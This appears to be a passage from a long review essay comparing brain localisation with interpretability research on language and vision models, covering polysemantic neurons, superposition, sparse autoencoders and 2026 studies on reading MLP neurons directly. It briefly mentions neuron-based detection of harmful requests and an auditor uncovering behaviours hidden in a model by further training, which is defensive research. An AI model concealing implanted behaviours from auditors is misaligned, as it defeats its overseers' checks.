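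Anderson's count pools results from different people's brains, so it is vulnerable to the averaging problem. He found a similar pattern when he divided the cortex into nearly a thousand smaller regions, but this does not correct for misalignment between people. Interventions provide better evidence of reuse. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment in which sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. Magnetic stimulation then showed that their visual cortex had begun to contribute to touch. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex is sensitive to the grammar of spoken sentences.

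What an area responds to most can also change within minutes. In another study covered in the review, people searched videos for either humans or vehicles, and almost every region of the cortex shifted its responses towards whatever they were looking for. A face area defined while people passively look at pictures may respond differently during a task.

Reuse weakens the idea that an area has one function for life. It does not show that function is spread evenly, because an area can acquire a second function and still perform both better than its neighbours could. Noble and colleagues, who favour distributed accounts, explicitly reject equipotentiality and expect basic sensory and automatic functions to have more specialised circuits. They argue that newer abilities should be harder to localize because more existing tissue was available for reuse when those abilities evolved.

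### Recording across a whole brain

The most extensive evidence for distributed activity comes from mice. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. The laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, and about 76,000 of these neurons met the team's strict standard for a well-isolated single cell.

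Some signals spread much more widely than others. Responses to the patch appeared briefly in the classical visual areas, then in a set of midbrain and hindbrain areas that also carried the animal's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were as widespread, or nearly so. In some blocks of trials the patch appeared more often on one side, and a companion paper found that 20 to 30 percent of areas, from early visual structures to motor ones, carried the mouse's expectation about the side.

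Earlier researchers who found a movement signal in one area could not tell whether neighboring areas had it too, because laboratories recorded single areas one at a time and used different tasks. The newer recordings cover many areas, but they are still correlational, like Haxby's patterns. A movement signal in visual cortex may be a copy that helps the animal discount motion caused by its own body, so silencing that cortex might not stop the animal from turning the wheel.

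Neuroscientists therefore have good evidence of specialised areas for early vision, motion, colour, faces and the control of particular muscles, and of a specialised network for language. Movement, reward and the animal's general state influence activity across most of the brain. These findings are compatible because nearly every area can receive and use signals about movement, while only a few have the connections needed to identify a person from their face. Choices and expectations lie between these extremes. The mouse recordings show which areas carry these signals, but researchers will need to intervene in many areas to find out which ones the animal relies on.

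## Why did interpretability move from neurons to learned features?

Interpretability researchers with a copy of an artificial network can record all of its units at once, which nobody can do with a brain, and can switch off any of them. They still began much as Hubel and Wiesel had, by asking what makes a single unit fire. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found model neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves at one angle. They could read from the weights how the network builds these detectors out of simpler ones. When they set the weights by hand to match their account, the new detectors behaved much like the originals. After thousands of hours of this work, they believed that people could understand the typical model neuron.

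### The cat-and-car neuron

One model neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers tested whether it was detecting something common to all three, since a car's headlights and grille look a little like a face. They generated images that excited the model neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. The researchers called such model neurons polysemantic.

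Polysemantic model neurons make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine them separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a possible source of the mixing. In one layer, a model neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no such detector, and the car signal was instead spread over several model neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Because a photograph rarely shows both a car and a dog, later layers can usually distinguish the two. This resembles mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, but an animal's task may require it to combine a picture with a rule, whereas no task requires combining cats with cars.

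Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on text that strongly activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. An explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The vast majority scored poorly, and fewer than 1 percent reached 0.8.

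Even the highest-scoring explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, an MLP neuron fired for 64 percent of the phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only half of the phrases for which the neuron fired. One neuron that was said to respond to days of the week fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday. The team also copied a neuron's activity from one text into another and found no evidence that this activity carried the concept named in the explanation to the model's output.

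A low score could mean that GPT-4 explains badly (people did better) or that the MLP neuron has no simple explanation. To find out, OpenAI's researchers searched for directions that mix many MLP neurons and are easy to explain. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the average score in one layer was 0.147 for MLP neurons and 0.718 for the directions. The comparison favors the directions, because the search selected them for this score. But it shows that GPT-4 could explain something in that layer, and that single MLP neurons were mostly the wrong units to explain.

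There were exceptions. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found that early layers represent a phrase such as "social security" through combinations of polysemantic MLP neurons. In the middle layers, single MLP neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. (In 2026, researchers reopened the question of how many MLP neurons are like this.)

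### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in a network small enough to understand completely. The input is a list of numbers, $x$, one for each feature. The network squeezes this list into fewer dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, then tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

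Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and each entry of $W^{T}W$ is the overlap between two directions. The bias $b$ shifts every reading up or down, and the ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. Training reduces the error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ determines how much an error on feature $i$ costs. The other key quantity is sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input.

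Suppose a network has to represent five equally important features in two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction of length 1 and space the directions at 72-degree intervals around a circle. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, its neighbours each receive a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings these readings down to zero, which the ReLU can't do alone because they are positive. The table lists the network's output for three inputs.

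| Active features | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network outputs the right feature, but its value is too low. (Making all five arrows 20 percent longer and lowering the bias to −0.45 brings it back to 1.) When two neighbouring features are active, the network outputs both correctly. But if the two active features are not neighbours, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU sets to zero. The absent feature between them receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the network outputs only a feature that is not present.

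Sparsity determines how often this happens. If each feature is independently active 5 percent of the time, exactly one is active in about 20 percent of inputs, and a non-neighbouring pair is active alone in about 1 percent. If each is active half the time, both figures are about 16 percent, and the arrangement is nearly useless. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks at the 5 percent level, the features formed a regular pentagon. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and did not represent the other three.

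The team also trained a network to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to overlap first and the most important ones last. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped, because nothing filtered out the false readings.

The two dimensions in this example are not model neurons, since rotating the whole pentagon would change nothing. When the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer, the layer's axes were no longer interchangeable with other directions, and features began to line up with them. Some model neurons then represented one feature and others represented several, and the polysemantic ones became more common as sparsity increased. This could explain the cat-and-car neuron, but the team said it was very unclear how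 much of the toy model would apply to real networks.

Polysemantic model neurons can also form without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with four equally common situations, A to D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. A single model neuron can only be on or off. If it fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two:

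$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82, \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Bricken's team had hoped to make MLP neurons readable by training language models without superposition. They gave up partly because the neurons still had several meanings when activity was forced to be sparse. Neurons with several meanings give lower error than neurons with one, even when nothing overlaps.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

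The alternative was to leave the model as it was and look for the directions afterwards with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The encoder calculates how active each feature is in an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

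Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the pattern that the encoder looks for, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, with a length of 1, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

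Because the dictionary has more entries than the activations have dimensions, many combinations of entries can rebuild the same vector. The penalty determines which combination the SAE uses, and it is not always the correct one. In the pentagon, the features at 0 and 144 degrees, both active at strength 1, produce the same vector as the feature at 72 degrees with a strength of 0.62. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the correct description and $0.62\lambda$ for the false one, so an SAE would use the false one. The method relies on such coincidences being rare.

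### An Arabic feature and the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors, and analysed one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was highly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No MLP neuron responded the same way. The closest match responded to a mixture of other languages, and the feature had sizeable weights on 27 MLP neurons. A very similar feature appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random start.

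The team had picked this feature because it was easy to test, so they also compared typical features with typical MLP neurons. One team member rated how interpretable each was without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a team at Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held this feature at ten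 times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and also to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Amplifying the feature made the model produce an error message for code that had no error, and strongly suppressing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have had without the bug. This is much better evidence than a list of activating examples, because the feature had the expected effect in both directions. Few of these features closely matched a single MLP neuron. In a random sample, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any MLP neuron in an earlier layer.

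### Do the features depend on the dictionary?

A larger dictionary contains more features, and more specific ones. Of three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This pattern, which researchers call feature splitting, makes it hard to say how many features the model itself has, or which dictionary lists them.

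Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in their small model and were not very worried. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. The dictionary's exact size would then matter little, just as a zoologist can usefully talk about birds without listing every species.

Later results count against the stronger part of this conjecture. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found that features from large dictionaries often break down into more general ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, breaks down into features such as scientist, Germany and famous person. If large dictionaries contain compound features and small ones leave features out, neither is a list of basic units. In the same year Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations of Llama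 3 8B from different random starts, and only about 30 percent of the features recurred. They still consider the features useful as one convenient way to divide up the activations, but not as a complete list of what the model uses. That conclusion seems right, although some features, like the Arabic one, may still recur consistently.

Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting, because it makes a feature's label misleading. Suppose a model represents the word "lion" with two perpendicular directions, one for the word and one for "starts with L", each with a strength of 1. An SAE that uses both incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If its "lion" entry instead points halfway between them, that entry alone gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. Minimising the penalty therefore leads to the merged entry, and the "starts with L" feature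 doesn't activate on "lion". Someone who checks only the words that activate the feature will find that they all start with L and miss the exception.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. They train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require the small one to reconstruct the activations by itself. A general feature in the small dictionary must therefore stay active even when a specific feature found only in the large one also applies. This reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

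### Good scores from random networks

A method that finds features in a trained model should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, then had a language model write and test explanations for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

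That last result suggests why the random networks did so well. If a word always enters a network as the same vector, even random weights turn it into a recognisable pattern, and an SAE can find a feature for that word. Such a feature is easy to explain, though the network has learned nothing. Consistent with this, features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

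Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. They too found features for single tokens, but couldn't make sense of most of the others. The two studies therefore disagree more about whether an automatic score can replace looking at the features than about SAEs. Bricken's team also has evidence that the random-network results don't address. Their SAE never receives information about how a feature affects the model's output, so when that effect matches the feature's meaning, as it did for the Arabic feature, the match has to come from the model.

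### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and a model that runs on reconstructed activations predicts text less well. Bricken and colleagues compared this loss with the loss from switching off the whole MLP layer. Their main dictionary recovered 79 percent of what the layer contributes, and their largest recovered 94.5 percent. In a model with many layers, a gap that looks small can mean a large loss of ability. When OpenAI inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, performance dropped to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

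Defenders attribute the gap to rare features that the dictionary is too small to include, and there is good evidence that many are missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Nearly two-thirds of the entries in their largest dictionary were never active in a test on ten million tokens, so adding entries doesn't necessarily add working features.

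Enough computing power would let SAEs capture the rare features they miss, but some of what is missing may not consist of separate directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Two coordinates describe the circle completely, and adding two days is a rotation. An SAE can give each day its own feature, but a list of seven features does not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

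In 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters it has written on the current line, so that it can start a new line in the right place. The model represents the count as a position on a curve through several dimensions, and dictionary features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, much as place cells divide up a room. The researchers could use both descriptions, and the features helped them find the curve. SAEs are therefore still useful when the structure is curved, but a feature can be one stretch of a larger object, and someone has to notice that object to understand the computation.

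### Known concepts and unknown causes

SAEs have also done poorly on some practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Detectors built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe, a simple detector trained directly on the model's activations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

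This was a fair test of whether SAE features are the best units for detecting harm, and they were not. It is less informative about their other uses. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If researchers already have labelled examples of harmful requests, they can train a probe and don't need a dictionary. But they can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, and probably no one would have thought to look for a single direction that covers both misspelled variables and division by zero.

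After finding a feature, researchers still have to work out what it does, and the usual descriptions are a poor guide. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of informal results, describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words related to it. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly fed into later features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

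The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5. With only the text that most strongly activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the better score is still far from perfect, but most feature labels are based on strongly activating text, the evidence that gave the worse score.

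## Can the neurons of a language model be read after all?

Researchers accepted the faults of learned features because they believed that MLP neurons were worse. That belief was based on a few examples from vision models and on small or old language models. In 2026 several groups retested it on newer models, and most of their results favour individual MLP neurons.

### Two hundred MLP neurons for one task

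An MLP layer's output is a vector that combines the activations of all its hidden units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of that vector, not with the hidden units. This put the model's own units at a disadvantage, because nothing ties a concept to any one coordinate of the output. The hidden units' axes are special because a non-linear function is applied to each unit separately.

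They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

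where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole preference. The team also ran the reverse test, in which they disabled only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

Using hidden activations instead of outputs made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. SAE features still did slightly better until the team changed how it estimated each unit's influence on the output. The usual method averages the output's sensitivity to a unit over several intermediate activations, which is noisy in deep models. The new one replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations and needs a single pass. With both changes, about 200 MLP neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, so their circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they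 are parts of the model itself.

Verb agreement is an easy case, so the team also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential MLP neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Choosing neurons by their descriptions could easily make the results look better than they are, but the team also tested each group by amplifying or suppressing it. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, steering one MLP neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

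### Cats, cars and dogs again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire revisited the vision examples that had first raised doubts about reading individual neurons. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which described a car signal that seemed to be hidden among model neurons for dogs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the new essay, argues that this was a misreading, because no later model neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that Cammarata ever saw.

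InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable model neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the model neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Because the size did not change, this is strong evidence against the idea that the network had mixed concepts because it ran out of model neurons. Smaller versions had broader categories, such as one model neuron for many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things either.

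For language models, Cammarata counts the two signs of an MLP neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which two readings of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, determine the activation $a$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ is 3, the gate is open, and a $u$ of 2 or −2 gives an activation $a$ of 5.7 or −5.7. If $g$ is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the same values of $u$ give activations no larger than 0.3 in magnitude. The MLP neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. They also usually occur on different inputs.

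In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, the median MLP neuron in Anthropic's small model got the lowest possible interpretability score. The results differ partly because an MLP neuron with two unrelated poles now counts as two clean units instead of one messy one. The models in the 2023 studies also had no gates.

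The estimate also depends on what counts as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a unit gains new meanings during training, each close to one it already has. One MLP neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To someone who saw only the finished unit, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated. But almost any two things can be linked by a chain of associations if someone can choose the links afterwards. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide a check, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern held wherever it was possible to watch the units develop.

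### Predicting when an MLP neuron fires

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas quantitatively in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP layers into many small blocks called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent.

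Haxby could only decode the brain's weak responses, but Tigges and colleagues could remove the model's weak responses. Doing so raised its average loss only slightly, though a small average increase can hide a large failure on rare or difficult text.

The team then traced which earlier MLP neurons had caused each strong activation and which later ones used it. They grouped similar circuits into "modes". Most MLP neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team accepts that some are truly polysemantic.

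AI agents also ran experiments on individual MLP neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with the description. It would not reveal that the unit from 2023 described as detecting days of the week did not respond to Thursday.

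In a second, harder test, the researchers switched off an MLP neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a judge model had guessed from its description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that this kind of replacement could undo. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the rest of the model gets from these neurons. Huang and colleagues had found no sign of this in GPT-2 XL. The agents could also write text that made MLP neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

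### What an MLP neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, accept that many unrelated inputs can make the same MLP neuron fire, and ask instead what the neuron adds to the model when it fires. Experimenters who record concept cells can seldom ask this, because they see what makes a cell fire but not what downstream cells do with the signal. In a transformer, the MLP neuron's output vector, which is part of the model's weights, specifies what the neuron adds.

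One MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, although the questions have nothing obvious in common. Earlier studies relied on automatic descriptions of what activates a neuron, and the one for this neuron did not mention John.

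In a worse form of superposition, an MLP neuron for cats and cars could add a little of both every time it fired, so that a picture of a cat would also produce a false hint of a car, which other neurons would have to cancel. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases. They also moved the outputs of MLP neurons to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare what an early layer writes with what a late layer reads without first translating between them.

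This answers one complaint about polysemantic units, but they can still be a poor guide to what a conversation is about. An MLP neuron that contributes "John" both to Bible study and to conversations about password cracking, where John the Ripper is a common tool, is little help in telling whether a user is asking about cracking passwords.

Whether the John unit means one thing depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests that are in use: whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. The John unit does not fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it seems to play a single causal role. The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one variable that the model's computation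 uses, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, Shone and Dunlap asked a better question than the 2023 studies did, because a list of activating texts is only indirect evidence about either condition.

### More MLP neurons in larger models

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts), and measured how many MLP neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose because the largest has 36 times as many.

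| Family | Size (parameters) | MLP neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with each MLP neuron having one job, because a larger model may do more with each token. But they suggest that reading MLP neurons won't make a model easy to understand. The largest Gemma needs about 4,600 of them per layer for each token, whereas fewer than 300 dictionary features were active per token in the layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic studied. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and different standards of accuracy. Arora's circuits were much smaller because they had to explain only the choice between two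 forms of a verb.

Tigges and colleagues may also have chosen an unusually favourable model. It has a shared expert that processes every token, which they left intact. If that expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active MLP neurons, not 7.8 percent, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert units look selective largely because the router sends them similar tokens. The units looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the same tokens. Nobody has run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

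Ordinary text may also be too easy a test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people study the insides of models partly to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen. It recommends tests on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on attempts to trick a model into harmful behaviour. An MLP neuron with one function on ordinary web pages might have another on such inputs, and a rare second function would hardly affect an average.

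Tigges and colleagues located most of each unit's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd, and their descriptions work better there than for the weaker activations in between. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether a unit's examples form a recognisable group. MLP neurons did about as well as learned features when only the strongest activations were used, but noticeably worse when examples came from the whole range. Cammarata replies that weak activations mostly add related things, such as other voyages and steam engines for a Titanic unit. That is plausible for the examples in the essay, but the 90 percent estimate changes with how far down the range one looks, as Cammarata admits.

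### Superposition in the stream

A model could have readable MLP neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than within an MLP layer, where each neuron has its own axis. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 10,240 MLP neurons in each of its 34 layers, or about 348,000 in total. They all write to a stream with only 2,560 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

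Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A simple estimate shows how quickly the noise grows. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.02 in this model. If $k$ unrelated units each write to the stream with a strength of 1, the accidental overlaps add up to a false reading of about

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

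That is 0.2 for 100 units and 0.63 for 1,000, compared with 1 for a real signal. Training can arrange directions better than chance, and a non-linear MLP neuron can filter out small false readings, as the bias and the ReLU did in the pentagon. But if the MLP neurons also held overlapping features, they would add noise at the point where the model could otherwise have removed it. Linsefors doubts that extra machinery to correct the errors would be worthwhile.

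There is also some direct evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. Goodfire used a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts, and found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons stored extra features in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons. This inference assumes that the method detects every part, but it could easily miss a rare one.

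Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe MLP neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context. They agree with Linsefors about the stream, and they point out a problem there. Components communicate through a space with too few dimensions, so the weights can show a strong connection between two components that never interact on real text, or whose interaction is useless or harmful. A researcher who understood every MLP neuron perfectly could therefore still be misled about which ones work together.

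### What remains of the case for learned features

Anthropic researchers justified their dictionaries in 2023 by writing that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". That claim now looks mostly wrong for the strong activations of MLP neurons in the later layers of current models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many learned features are MLP neurons. They studied transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. They called a feature a neuron feature if both the pattern it detects and the vector it writes closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. Seven of eight features that track the position in a line of text, like those Anthropic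 had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, followed the response of a single MLP neuron.

The neuron features were also more consistent across training runs. When the researchers trained small dictionaries from two random starts, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. A dictionary with a million entries had only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions, which may partly explain why they didn't recur. Better training might therefore make more of them stable.

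Learned features still do some things better than neurons. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a unit that responded to each. The text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the phrase in 76 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for MLP neurons. Gemma 3 4B also seems to have no MLP neuron for "red" in the layer they examined. When it translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active together, and transcoder features that combine two to four MLP neurons respond cleanly to the colour. The researchers are unsure whether the model uses such combinations as units.

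In practice, MLP neurons have much the same strengths and weaknesses as features, but they need no additional training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by the text that activated them and by their outputs, without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, which had also outperformed SAE features. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

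The residual stream, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, has no neurons of its own because no non-linear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. The output vectors of MLP neurons can supply some of the directions needed to read it, but attention heads also write to it.

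## Is one attention behaviour spread over many heads?

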